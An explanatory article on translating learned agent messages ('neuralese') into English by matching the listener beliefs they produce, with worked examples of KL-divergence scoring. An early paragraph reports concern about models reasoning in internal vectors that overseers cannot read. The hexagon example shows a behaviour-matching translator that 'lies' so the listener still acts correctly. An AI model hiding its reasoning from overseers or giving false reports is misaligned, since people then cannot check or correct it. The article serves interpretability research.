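# Translating neural agents' messages into natural language by matching the beliefs they produce

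## Agents that learn their own messages, and why they are hard to read

Neural networks trained together on a shared task can learn to send each other messages, often as long vectors (ordered lists of numbers) that no person can read. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) calls these messages "neuralese" and proposes a way to translate them into English. Its leading example is a driving game in which two cars have to cross the same junction without seeing each other, and avoid a crash by exchanging vectors. Nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether the vectors give each car's coordinates at every step or only announce that it is now crossing. The speaker is the agent or person who sends a message, and the listener is the one who receives it and acts. The proposed method pairs each vector with the English phrase that would leave a listener with the same beliefs about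 the speaker's situation.

The meaning of "neuralese" has broadened since 2017, when Andreas and colleagues wrote of "an artificial language we might call 'neuralese'", meaning the messages that agents send each other. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* applied the word to reasoning inside a single language model, which would feed its own internal vectors back to itself instead of writing out its steps in English. That sense reached a wider public in September 2026, after *The Information* reported that OpenAI's model Astra did more of its reasoning internally. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains the worry and gives OpenAI's reply that Astra is not a neuralese model. Baronchelli (2026), in *Neuralese in plain English*, recounts that by December a Microsoft safety report was using the word for any AI reasoning or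 communication that people cannot see or cannot understand. The same week, Scribner (2026), in *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*, described it to readers of the news site Axios as a mathematical language in which models both reason and communicate. Below, neuralese has its 2017 meaning, the learned vectors that one neural agent sends another.

### How the messages arise

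Agents have a reason to communicate only when each lacks something that another knows. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) created this situation in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents share a reward, but each observes only part of the world, and they communicate over a limited-bandwidth channel. No one assigns meanings to the messages in advance. Sending a message brings no reward directly and doesn't change the environment, so it helps only if the receiver acts better as a result.

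Andreas and colleagues used a generic agent of this kind. At each time step, the agent's network takes in an observation, its memory vector from the previous step, and the other agent's last message. In the driving game, the observation is the car's position, orientation, goal, and road map. The memory vector has 256 numbers and the message has 64. The network computes a value for every available action, a new memory vector, and a new message. An action's value, written Q, is the network's estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but early in training it often picks one at random to explore.

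Training compares these estimates with the rewards received. When an estimate is wrong, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each number inside the network contributed to the error, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. The message is also a set of numbers in this computation, and it connects the speaker's network to the listener's. Backpropagation can therefore trace the listener's error through the message to the weights that produced it. In effect, the speaker gets a correction for each of the 64 numbers it sent.

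The alternative is to let an agent choose messages as it chooses actions and learn from reward alone. Foerster and colleagues tried both methods and used a small example to show why trial and error struggles. Agent 1 sees a random bit and sends one bit to agent 2, which sees another random bit and then picks one of two actions. Both agents receive +1 or −1 depending on whether the two observed bits and the action add up to an even or odd number. Until the agents share a code, every message yields an average reward of zero, so the reward doesn't show agent 1 how to improve. An error signal sent back through the channel depends on what agent 2 saw and did in each round, so it does not cancel out. In a harder task, where each agent had to convey a handwritten digit to the other at one bit per step, agents with a connected channel learned a binary code for the digits, while those relying on trial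 and error did not learn the task at all.

Noise in the channel also affects the messages. Foerster and colleagues allowed real-valued messages during training but only bits afterwards. In their prisoners' riddle (described below), random noise pushed the messages into two well-separated groups, so rounding them to 0 or 1 lost little. Andreas and colleagues added milder noise, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and left the messages continuous. Noise is also convenient for translation, because a given situation then produces a spread of vectors instead of one exact vector, and we can ask how probable a particular vector is in that situation.

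No human sentences are used in this process. Reward alone shapes the code, so the agents can settle on any code that earns it. In *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning*, Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni (2016) found that such a code can be far from human meanings. They used a reference game, in which a speaker must tell a listener which of several visible items is the target. Their version had two pictures. The speaker sent a single symbol, and both agents scored if the listener pointed to the right picture. As a check, they cut the vocabulary to two symbols. The agents still came close to solving the game, although two symbols should be far too few to tell apart every possible pair of objects. The agents' weights showed that they were using the symbols to compare low-level features of the images. For example, the speaker might send symbol 1 if the third number describing the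 target was larger than the third number describing the other picture. Lazaridou and colleagues call this cheating "in a sense", but acknowledge that it is the best strategy with two symbols.

### States, contexts and beliefs

Translating such a code requires a definition of meaning that does not depend on words. Andreas and colleagues base theirs on the speaker state x_a, which is what the speaker observes when it sends a message; the listener context x_b, which is what the listener observes when the message arrives; and the agents' policies. A policy gives the probability that an agent sends each message and takes each action, given what it observes. Its speaking half, p(z | x_a), is the probability of sending message z in state x_a. Its acting half is the probability of each action, given the listener's own observation and the message. Together, the two halves amount to a language because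 they determine when a speaker sends a message and how a listener responds. People also have such a policy, and Andreas and colleagues estimate its speaking half by fitting a small network to records of what human players said in which states.

A listener who knows how speakers behave can work backwards from a message to the situation that probably prompted it. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

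β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) · p(x_a, x_b) / Σ p(z | x_a′) · p(x_a′, x_b)

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible speaker states x_a′. The result, β(z, x_b), is the belief distribution, which gives the probabilities a Bayesian listener assigns to speaker states after receiving message z in context x_b. The formula multiplies each state's probability before the message by the probability that a speaker in that state would send it, then rescales the products to sum to one.

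Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver waiting at the edge of a junction assigns probability 0.5 to the other car approaching the junction, 0.2 to its being inside, and 0.3 to its being past it. The driver then receives a vector z, which agents send nine times in ten when they are inside the junction and one time in ten otherwise.

| Where the other car is | Belief before | Chance of sending z there | Product | Belief after |
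|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Inside | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Past | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The products add up to 0.26, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The position that was least likely is now by far the most likely. A listener in another context, such as one who had just watched an empty road for several seconds, would start from different probabilities and end with different ones after receiving the same vector, which is why the definition includes x_b.

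It remains to compare two belief distributions. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution β is from another, β′:

KL(β ‖ β′) = Σ β(x_a) · log( β(x_a) / β′(x_a) )

The divergence is the average, over all states, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighted by the probabilities in β. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more; with natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For example, suppose the same waiting driver hears a human phrase. "Crossing now" leads to beliefs of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 for the three positions, while "I'm through" leads to 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The divergence from the beliefs that z produced is 0.04 nats for the first phrase and 1.24 for the second, so "crossing now" is a much better translation in this context. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping the two distributions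 changes 1.24 to 1.29. Belief matching means choosing the message that produces the closest beliefs by this measure.

### Reading messages before 2017

Earlier researchers had mostly interpreted their agents' messages by inspecting them. In *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) trained up to ten cars at a time to pass through a junction. Each car saw only the cells next to it and received an average of the other cars' internal vectors. In the best version, collisions occurred in 1.6% of runs, compared with 9.4% for the same network without communication. Sukhbaatar and colleagues plotted the message vectors in two dimensions. Most were close to zero, as if the cars were usually silent, but some formed distinct clusters. They then ran the simulation with only two cars and recorded both cars' positions whenever one braked. For each of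 three clusters, the car sending the vectors was consistently in one particular place (or one of two places, for one cluster), and the other car braked where braking would avoid a collision.

This analysis is useful, but it doesn't settle what the messages mean. If a car sends a vector from one spot and this makes another car brake, the vector could mean "I am here" or "stop". The clusters fit both readings, so whoever is looking at the plot has to choose between them.

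Foerster and colleagues had an easier job because their channels were narrow. In one of their tasks, based on a well-known riddle, prisoners visit a room one at a time in random order and can communicate only through the position of a light switch. They win if one of them correctly announces that all have visited. From a thousand games with three prisoners, Foerster and colleagues extracted a decision tree, which showed that after the second day the switch recorded whether one or two prisoners had already visited. For the digit task, they plotted which bit an agent sent at each step for each digit. A single bit can be tabulated exhaustively in this way, but a message of sixty-four continuous numbers cannot.

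Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, measured how closely their agents' symbols matched human categories instead of relying on inspection. The agents played a reference game with photographs of 463 kinds of object, which psychologists had already sorted into 20 categories such as weapons and mammals. The researchers grouped the objects by the symbol the speaker used most for each, then calculated the percentage of objects that belonged to the most common category in their group. The best speaker scored 46%, 27 percentage points above chance. A simpler speaker design used only two of its 100 available symbols, roughly one for living and one for non-living things, and the agents still won 99% of their games.

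They then pulled the code towards English by having the speaker spend half its training naming pictures from a list of 100 labels. The category score rose to 70%. When the target was an object the speaker had learned to name, it sent exactly the right label 47% of the time. On a separate set of photographs, mostly of things outside the list, people who saw the label picked the right one of two pictures 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For example, the speaker sent "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people chose the right picture. But this method changes how the agents speak, so it doesn't help someone who wants to understand agents that have already settled on a code. Andreas and colleagues add that it depends on supervised labels and is specific to reference games. There is no obvious list of object names for a car's message about its route.

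Ordinary machine translation learns from parallel text, sentences that bilingual people have already translated. No such text exists for neuralese because it has no bilingual speakers. The nearest substitute would be to collect the states in which agents send a given vector and see what people say in the same states. But Andreas and colleagues point out that two speakers in the same position may convey different things. For example, a car may transmit its coordinates where a human driver would say "going now". The researchers do have records of agents playing with agents and of people playing with people. The messages in the two records differ, but the game is the same, with the same roads and possible positions, so listeners in both have the same range of things to believe.

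## What a translation should preserve: usage, belief or behaviour

A human phrase z′ might count as a translation of an agent's message vector z because speakers use the two in the same situations, because the two leave a listener with the same beliefs, or because they make the listener act in the same way. These criteria often select the same phrase, but when they don't, the choice of criterion determines what a reader of the translation learns about the agent.

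Ordinary machine translation relies on usage. It translates a phrase z as the phrase z′ with the highest p(z′ | z), the probability of finding z′ where z occurs. This works well on parallel text because a bilingual person wrote each z′ to convey what z conveys, so frequent pairing is good evidence of shared meaning.

Belief matching compares p(x_a | z, x_b), the belief distribution after message z in context x_b, with the distribution after message z′. It suits someone who wants to know what an agent is reporting, such as where the other car is.

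Behaviour matching compares p(u_b | z, x_b), the probability of each action u_b the listener might take after message z. It suits a team of people and machines that only needs to complete a task. If a driver waits at the junction after either of two messages, the messages are equivalent by this standard, even if the first means that the other car is approaching and the second means that it is already crossing. Andreas and colleagues call the belief criterion "semantic" and the behaviour criterion "pragmatic".

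### Why shared usage misleads

Without bilingual speakers, a translator can still estimate p(z′ | z) by going through the states of the game:

p(z′ | z) ∝ Σ p(z′ | x) · p(z | x) · p(x)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the sum runs over all states x. Under this method, called co-occurrence translation, a phrase scores highly if people often say it in the states where agents often send the vector.

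In a talk on their work, Andreas and colleagues used a simple example to show how co-occurrence translation goes wrong. The question is about a formula with an integral. People answer "not sure" or "dunno", while the machine answers "yes". Because these answers often occur together, the method translates the machine's "yes" as "not sure".

To see how belief matching avoids the mistake, suppose that half of a set of hard mathematical statements are true, and that the machine always identifies them correctly. A person recognises one in ten of the true statements and says "yes" to those, recognises one in ten of the false ones and says "no", and says "not sure" to the rest. The machine has just said "yes", so a listener who knows how it behaves is certain that the statement is true.

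| Human phrase | How often people say it where the machine says "yes" | Listener's belief that the statement is true | KL divergence from the belief after the machine's "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not sure" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| "yes" | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| "no" | 0 | 0 | infinite |

Co-occurrence translation chooses the first row, and belief matching chooses the second. More recordings would not help co-occurrence translation, because they would only confirm the figure of 0.90. Its problem is that people and machines use different strategies in the same state.

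In the extreme case, people say the same phrase in every state. *Communication and Representation* (2020) points out that, in general, a sign conveys nothing if the sender sends it whatever it observes, because the sign doesn't change the probability of any state. Yet such a phrase has a p(z′ | z) of 1 for every vector z, so co-occurrence translation would give it as the meaning of everything the agents send. Belief matching can instead find a phrase that corresponds closely to the vector, even when people rarely use it.

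### A hexagon and two levers

Preserving belief and preserving behaviour can also lead to different translations, and Andreas and colleagues constructed a small game in which they do. A speaker receives one of three shapes, which the listener can't see. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the shape's size. One language has a separate name for each shape. The other has only two words, "few" for shapes with few sides and "many" for shapes with many.

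Suppose the shapes are a large triangle, a large hexagon and a small octagon, all equally likely. Speakers of the first language always win. In the second language, "few" can only mean the triangle, so the listener correctly pulls "large". But "many" is equally likely to mean the large hexagon or the small octagon, so the listener has to guess. On average, the pair wins two times in three.

Suppose a speaker of the first language says "hexagon", and a translator has to pass this on to a listener who knows only the second. A listener who knew the first language would be certain that the shape was the hexagon and would always pull "large".

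| Translation | Belief: triangle, hexagon, octagon | Divergence in belief | Chance of pulling "large" | Divergence in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "few" | 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 1 | 0 |
| "many" | 0, ½, ½ | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | ½ | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The belief column follows from the definition of KL divergence. All the probability after "hexagon" is on one shape, so only that shape contributes to the sum. After "many", its probability is one half, so the divergence is 1 · ln(1 / ½) = ln 2. After "few", its probability is zero, so the divergence is infinite. The behaviour column comes from the same calculation for the two levers, assuming that a listener who can't decide tosses a coin.

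Belief matching therefore translates "hexagon" as "many", which is vague but true. Behaviour matching translates it as "few", which is false but makes the listener pull the right lever. Andreas and colleagues use the word "lie", in quotation marks, for what such a translator does.

The team wins more often if the translator sends a false message for the hexagon. A belief-matching translator would send "few" for the triangle and "many" for the other two shapes, and the team would win two times in three, as often as two native speakers of the poorer language. A behaviour-matching translator would send "few" for both large shapes and "many" for the octagon. The team would then win five times in six if the listener tosses a coin after "many", and every time if the listener always pulls "small" after "many". But after every hexagon, the listener would be certain that the shape was a triangle.

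### Why Andreas and colleagues chose belief

Andreas and colleagues wanted people to understand the agents as well as play alongside them. In their talk, they list diagnosing errors and learning from the agents' solutions among the purposes of translation. A person who reads "few" for every hexagon can do neither. They might wrongly conclude that the agent mistakes hexagons for triangles or has no separate word for hexagons.

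Beliefs also remain useful when the task changes. Suppose someone relabels the levers "up to four sides" and "more than four". A listener who hears "many" for the hexagon now pulls the correct lever, while one who hears "few" pulls the wrong one. A dictionary built to match behaviour in one task would have to be rebuilt for the next.

If two messages produce the same beliefs in a listener who acts only on its beliefs and its own observation, the listener will do the same thing after either one. The reverse does not hold, because very different beliefs can lead to the same action. Exact matches are rare, but Andreas and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward a team can lose when beliefs nearly match. Belief matching is also more practical, because it needs only a model of how people speak, while behaviour matching needs a model of how people react to what they hear.

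*Translating Neuralese* concedes that behaviour would be the natural criterion if the only aim were to let people and agents work together as effectively as possible. KL divergence counts a confusion between two states in the same way however much it affects the team's results. In the hexagon example, confusing the hexagon with the triangle is harmless and confusing it with the octagon loses half the rounds, but belief matching ignores this difference. When the human language has no exact equivalent for a message, the closest phrase overall may blur the one distinction the task depends on. A system that has to warn a human driver of a collision has good reason to prefer whatever phrase makes the driver brake, but that phrase could be the worst choice for someone trying to find out what the system has learned.

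### From truth conditions to beliefs

The talk traces the belief criterion to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued in *Truth and Meaning* (1967) that stating the conditions under which a sentence is true gives its meaning. On this view, a theory of meaning for a language should yield, for every sentence, a statement such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white".

Davidson noticed that "'Snow is white' is true if and only if grass is green" is also correct, since both halves are true, yet nobody would accept "grass is green" as the meaning of "snow is white". This resembles the problem with "not sure" and "yes", where two expressions can be matched without meaning the same thing. Davidson answered that a theory must get every sentence of the language right, based on how each sentence is built. He found it hard to see how such a theory could pair "snow is white" with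 "grass is green".

Andreas and colleagues treated each vector and each phrase as an undivided whole, so they could not rely on structure. They relied instead on the variety of states to distinguish messages. If the game includes a state with white snow and brown grass, the two sentences produce different beliefs, and belief matching separates them. Otherwise, the two count as translations of each other.

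The talk uses the sentence "I'm going north" to move from truth conditions to beliefs. The first version of its meaning is a set of ticks and crosses marking the road situations where the sentence is true or false. The second replaces the marks with numbers such as 0.4, 0.2 and 0.001, which form a probability distribution over the states in which people say the sentence. The third is the belief that the sentence produces in a listener, which the talk presents as equivalent to the second. The two are equivalent if the listener knows how speakers behave and has no other information; a listener context x_b shifts the result. The advantage of the final definition is that it does not mention words, so it also applies to a vector of 64 numbers, which has a distribution over states just as a sentence does.

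A sentence's truth conditions can differ from its usage. Frank, Goodman and colleagues (2009), in *Informative Communication in Word Production and Word Learning*, give the example "I ate some of the cookies". The sentence is literally true even if the speaker ate them all, but listeners take it to mean some and not all, because a speaker who had finished the cookies would normally have worded it differently. The belief distribution includes this inference, since it depends on what speakers say in each state. The "semantic" criterion of Andreas and colleagues therefore already contains much of what linguists usually call pragmatics, the part of meaning that listeners work out from the speaker's choice of words.

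Frank and colleagues turned this reasoning into a model. They treat a meaning as a probability distribution over the objects in view, so a word that applies to two objects gives each a probability of one half. The speaker is more likely to choose a word when the KL divergence between the intended meaning and the word's meaning is smaller. If the speaker intends a single object, the divergence is the logarithm of the number of objects the word applies to, so the speaker prefers more specific words.

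Their example shows one red circle, one blue circle and four blue squares. For the red circle, "red" applies to one object and "circle" to two, so the speaker says "red" two times in three and "circle" one time in three. For the blue circle, "blue" applies to five objects and "circle" to two, so the speaker says "circle" five times in seven. Suppose a listener with no prior preference between the objects hears "circle". Truth conditions alone make the two circles equally likely, but Bayes' rule gives the blue one a probability of 68%, because a speaker who meant the red one would probably have said "red".

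Belief matching works much like this speaker. The intended meaning is the belief distribution of the agent's vector, and the translator looks for the human phrase whose distribution diverges least from it. "Many" is ln 2 away from "hexagon", and "circle" is ln 2 away from the red circle, because each word fits two objects where the speaker meant one. The main difference is that Frank and colleagues start from the objects a word literally fits, while Andreas and colleagues get its meaning from records of use.

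People seem to reason this way, at least in small displays. Frank and colleagues asked 700 participants to imagine a merchant abroad who points out one of six objects and names it with an unfamiliar word, such as "lipfy". The participants split a bet of $100 between two possible meanings, for example red and circular. For the display above, the model predicts a bet of $67 on "red", and the average bet was $70. Across all the displays, predictions and average bets correlated at 0.93.

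The model did less well with free descriptions. Forty-four people described photographs of toy balls from a set of 304 so that someone else could pick out the right one. The correlation between the model's predictions and the words people used was only 0.19, though it rose to 0.51 without the basic colour words.

Frank and Goodman (2012) later tested listeners directly in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*. They told participants that a speaker had used a word such as "blue" and asked them to bet on which object the speaker meant. The model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.99, or 0.87 without the cases where the model predicted complete certainty. Its starting probabilities came from a separate group, who bet on the same objects after being given a word they did not know. The results are good support for the Bayesian listener in the definition of belief,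 but only where experimenters can list every object and have measured what listeners expect beforehand.

### Signals about states and signals about acts

The distinction between belief and behaviour goes back to another philosopher, David Lewis. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis defined a convention as a regularity in behaviour that everyone in a group follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow as long as the others do. One of his examples is speaking Welsh in a Welsh-speaking community. He described the convention of a language as restricting both what people say and how they respond to what others say. An agent's policy divides in the same way, into one part for speaking and one for acting.

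Lewis also introduced the game that underlies most later work on the subject. In the game, as Skyrms (2008) describes it in *Signals*, a sender observes a randomly chosen state and sends a signal. A receiver who sees only the signal then chooses an act. Exactly one act is right for each state, and both players earn the same reward. *Communication and Representation* gives the lantern code of the American Revolution as an example. The sexton of a church hangs one lantern if the British are coming by land and two if by sea, and Paul Revere prepares the defences accordingly.

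One lantern is no better suited than two to mean "land". If the sexton and Revere both swapped the two signals, they would do equally well. Skyrms points out that this symmetry makes the signals purely conventional. The same symmetry is why nobody can tell what an agent's message vector means by studying its numbers.

Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much it changes probabilities, and distinguishes information about the state the sender observed from information about the act the receiver will perform. These correspond to the belief and behaviour criteria. His measure is also KL divergence, but he uses it to compare the probabilities before and after a signal, whereas belief matching compares the probabilities after two different messages.

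That difference matters because two messages can be equally informative and mean different things. In the earlier junction example, the vector z moves the driver's starting probabilities by 0.57 nats, "I'm through" by 0.55 and "crossing now" by 0.84. By amount of information alone, "I'm through" would be an almost perfect translation, although it gives the wrong location for the car. In a starker case from Skyrms, if Revere always prepared for the wrong attack, the lanterns would still carry the maximum information about both the enemy's route and Revere's response.

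In Lewis's simplest games, a translation of a successful code that preserves belief also preserves behaviour, and vice versa. Each state has its own right act, so two lanterns can equally well mean "they are coming by sea" or "prepare for an attack by sea". According to *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012), Lewis noticed that such signals seem to be part assertion and part instruction. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary explanations of indicatives and imperatives*, found this unclear enough to look for a way to separate statements from commands within the games.

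The criteria diverge when several states require the same act, as the two large shapes do in the lever game. Skyrms examined games with three states but only two signals and two acts, and in his simulations the players learned the most efficient code available. In the lever game, that code would use one signal for both large shapes and another for the small one. Agents that invent their own language for a task are therefore likely to group states by what the listener has to do. A belief distribution can show such a grouping because it spreads probability over all the states the agents group together.

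Belief matching can't show whether an agent is reporting or giving orders, because it treats vectors and phrases alike as evidence of the speaker's state. Sukhbaatar and colleagues' plots of their cars' messages left the same question open. If human drivers say "stop" in the same positions where agents send the vector z, "stop" is a good translation of z. If they say "I'm here" equally often in those positions, that phrase is just as good, so an imperative in the translation is no evidence that the agent issues commands.

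## How the translation score is computed

To translate an agent's message z, belief matching gives every phrase z′ on a fixed list a translation score, q(z, z′), and picks the phrase with the lowest score. The calculation has four inputs. The first two, the agent's policy and records of what people said in which states, describe the speakers. The third is a prior, p(x_a, x_b), the probability, before anyone sends a message, that a given speaker state and listener context occur together. Andreas and colleagues assume that the game's definition supplies this prior. The fourth is the phrase list, which for the driving game contains every message that the human players sent more than three times.

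### Fitting a model of each speaker

The score depends on the speakers only through p(z | x), the probability that a speaker in state x sends message z. In their talk, Andreas and colleagues say that sparsity makes it hard to estimate this probability by counting. A neural agent's message is a vector of 64 continuous numbers, which practically never occurs twice. People repeat phrases, but the players of the driving game sent only about 2,000 messages in total, so most phrases never came up in most states.

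Andreas and colleagues therefore fitted one small network to the humans and another to the agents. The human model takes a state and outputs a probability for every phrase on the list, and training raises the probability of the phrases players used. Since similar states usually lead to similar outputs, the model can also estimate what people would say in states no player encountered.

The agent's own network produces messages based on its memory of earlier steps as well as its current observation. Andreas and colleagues trained a second network to imitate these messages from the current observation alone, which they found simpler than sampling possible memories and averaging over them. The second network therefore leaves out any effect of memory on the messages. Both models have a single hidden layer of 128 units.

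The noise in the agents' channel now becomes useful. Suppose a message is a single number, and the agent's network produces 1.0 when the car is crossing and 0.4 when it is approaching. Without noise, a listener who receives 0.9 has received something that neither state can produce, and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. With noise of standard deviation 0.3 on each number, the probability density of z falls off smoothly with its distance from μ(x), the vector that the network produces in state x:

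p(z | x) ∝ exp( −‖z − μ(x)‖² / (2 · 0.3²) )

A message of 0.9 is then about 3.8 times as probable from a crossing car as from an approaching one. The formula omits a constant that is the same for every state, so it cancels in Bayes' rule.

Squared distances add up over the 64 numbers of a real message, so a vector can still produce very sharp beliefs. If every number in z is 0.1 away from the network's output for a crossing car and 0.2 away from its output for an approaching car, a crossing car is about 43,000 times as likely as an approaching car to send z. Few human phrases of one to three words distinguish between situations that strongly.

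### From speakers to beliefs, and from beliefs to a score

Bayes' rule turns each fitted speaker into a belief distribution β(z, x_b), which is proportional to p(z | x_a) · p(x_a, x_b). The agent model gives p(z | x_a) for a vector, and the human model gives it for a phrase. The listener's context enters only through the prior, which is the same for both, so any difference between β(z, x_b) and β(z′, x_b) comes from how the two kinds of speaker behave.

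Linguists use the same step in the Rational Speech Act framework. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes speakers and listeners in this framework as reasoning about each other in layers. β is the calculation that the listener in the top layer makes. The bottom layer is a listener who simply takes an utterance to be true. Belief matching has no counterpart to this layer because a vector has no literal meaning.

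A belief distribution belongs to one context. Two messages with the same meaning should produce the same beliefs in every context where they occur, so the translation score averages the KL divergence over contexts:

q(z, z′) = Σ p(x_a, x_b | z, z′) · KL( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) )

The sum runs over all pairs of speaker state and listener context, and each pair has the weight

p(x_a, x_b | z, z′) = p(x_a, x_b) · p(z | x_a) · p(z′ | x_a) / p(z, z′)

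The factor p(x_a, x_b) makes common situations count more than rare ones. The next two factors give more weight to states in which the agent tends to send the vector and people tend to say the phrase. The divisor p(z, z′) is the sum of all the numerators, so the weights add up to one.

Andreas and colleagues write p(z′), the overall frequency of the phrase, in place of this divisor, and then treat every phrase as equally frequent. This uniform prior is meant to keep a phrase's score from rising or falling merely because people say it often. Ordinary machine translation instead favours common phrases, because the translator maximises p(z | z′) · p(z′) in the formula that the talk takes from that field.

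### The phrase "crossing now" against the phrase "ok"

This example uses invented numbers to show the full calculation. The other car may be approaching the junction, crossing it, or past it. People say "ok" 60% of the time in all three states, and they rarely say "crossing now" unless they are crossing.

| Where the other car is | Prior | Agent sends z | People say "ok" | People say "crossing now" | Belief after z | Belief after "ok" | Belief after "crossing now" |
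|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/9 |
| Crossing | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 5/6 |
| Past | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/18 |

Co-occurrence translation multiplies the prior, the agent's probability and the human probability in each row, then adds up the rows:

"ok": 0.03 + 0.135 + 0.015 = 0.18

"crossing now": 0.001 + 0.0675 + 0.0005 = 0.069

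It picks "ok", even though this phrase leaves the listener's beliefs exactly where they were. Belief matching compares the last three columns:

KL to "ok": 1/6 · ln(1/3) + 3/4 · ln 3 + 1/12 · ln(1/3) ≈ 0.549

KL to "crossing now": 1/6 · ln(3/2) + 3/4 · ln(9/10) + 1/12 · ln(3/2) ≈ 0.022

It picks "crossing now" by a wide margin. People say this phrase only three times in ten when they are crossing, but that doesn't worsen its score. If they said it a tenth as often in every state, the beliefs in the last column would be the same.

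With a single listener context, the average in q has only one term, so these divergences are also the scores. Suppose there is a second, equally common context just after the start of a game, when the other car is approaching with probability 0.8 and is in each of the other places with probability 0.1. The divergences there are 0.511 for "ok" and 0.032 for "crossing now". This context gets less weight than the first because the car is less often in the junction, where the agent usually sends z. The weighted averages are 0.535 for "ok" and 0.025 for "crossing now".

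The weights must add up to one. Suppose that one driver in 10,000 says "hello", whatever the state. Like "ok", it gives the listener no information, and its proper score in the first context is also 0.549. But if we multiplied each divergence by the unscaled weights and assumed a uniform p(z′), "hello" would score 0.00002 and "crossing now" 0.0015, and a rare, uninformative phrase would become the best translation of almost any message. Dividing by the true p(z′) would restore the right order, with 0.165 for "hello" and 0.017 for "crossing now", but neither figure would be the true average because the weights still would not add up to one. To get the true average, we divide the weighted sum of the divergences by the sum of the weights.

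### Sampling and search

Real games have too many states for these sums. In the driving game, a car's position on an 8-by-8 grid, its heading and its goal can combine in up to 16,384 ways, and the states of two cars in about 268 million. For photographs, there is no complete list of states at all. Andreas and colleagues therefore estimate the score from samples. Their Algorithm 1, which Andreas (2018), in *Learning from Language*, also sets out in full, goes as follows:

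1. Draw n pairs (x_aᵢ, x_bᵢ) of speaker state and listener context from the prior.
2. For each pair, draw a distractor x′_aᵢ from p(X_a | x_bᵢ). This is another state that the speaker might have been in, given what the listener observes.
3. For each pair, compute the weight w̃ᵢ = p(z | x_aᵢ) · p(z′ | x_aᵢ), and divide it by the sum of all the weights to get wᵢ.
4. For each pair, compute the divergence kᵢ = Σ p(x | z, x_bᵢ) · log( p(x | z, x_bᵢ) / p(x | z′, x_bᵢ) ), where x runs over the sampled state and its distractor.
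5. Add up wᵢ · kᵢ to get the estimated score of z′.
6. Do this for every phrase on the list and return the one with the lowest score.

The prior does not appear in step 3 because common situations are already sampled more often. The algorithm shows one distractor for each pair, while the accompanying text describes a sequence of distractors.

Here is a run on the first context of the example, with four draws that happen to match the prior. Since the distractors also come from the prior, the beliefs in step 4 are the speaker's probabilities in the two states, rescaled to sum to one.

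| Sampled state | Distractor | Weight for "ok" | Divergence for "ok" | Weight for "crossing now" | Divergence for "crossing now" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | Crossing | 0.083 | 0.368 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Approaching | Past | 0.083 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Crossing | Approaching | 0.750 | 0.368 | 0.978 | 0.010 |
| Past | Approaching | 0.083 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |

The estimated scores are 0.307 for "ok" and 0.010 for "crossing now". The ranking is right, but both scores are well below the exact ones. Each comparison covers only two of the three states, so it misses part of the difference between the beliefs, and some pairs, such as approaching and past, show no difference at all. Drawing more distractors for each pair would correct this, because the beliefs would then cover more of the possible states, but drawing more pairs would not. With few distractors, an estimated score is useful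 for comparing phrases but not as a measurement in nats.

Step 4 also contains a trap for anyone who reimplements the method. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm in it splits into two terms. Leaving out the context for brevity:

log( p(x | z) / p(x | z′) ) = log( p(z | x) / p(z′ | x) ) + log( p(z′) / p(z) )

Andreas and colleagues treat the last term as constant for simplicity. This is harmless if the beliefs are rescaled over the sampled states, as in the run above, because rescaling restores what the constant leaves out. Without rescaling, the score again depends on how frequent the phrase is. In the three-state example, "ok" would then score −0.144 and "crossing now" 1.226, so belief matching would produce the error it was designed to avoid. Andreas and colleagues mention a normalisation step but don't make clear whether it applies to the beliefs or only to the weights. A negative score is a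 warning sign, because a true KL divergence is never below zero.

The search scores every candidate phrase and picks the one with the lowest score. In the talk's illustration, "going north" scores 0.5, "crossing the intersection" 2.3, "I'm done" 0.2 and "after you" 9.7, so the translation is "I'm done". With a few dozen phrases, as in the bird game, trying them all takes little computation. The search returns a phrase even when every candidate is poor, for example because the list lacks a suitable one, so the winning phrase's score is worth checking too.

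### What the direction of the divergence rewards

KL divergence is not symmetric, and q measures it from the beliefs the vector produces to those the phrase produces, so each state counts in proportion to its probability given the vector. If some drivers say "in the middle" half the time when they are crossing and never otherwise, a listener who hears it is certain that the car is crossing.

| Phrase | Belief: approaching, crossing, past | KL from vector to phrase | KL from phrase to vector |
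|---|---|---|---|
| "crossing now" | 1/9, 5/6, 1/18 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| "ok" | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.549 | 0.549 |
| "in the middle" | 0, 1, 0 | infinite | 0.288 |

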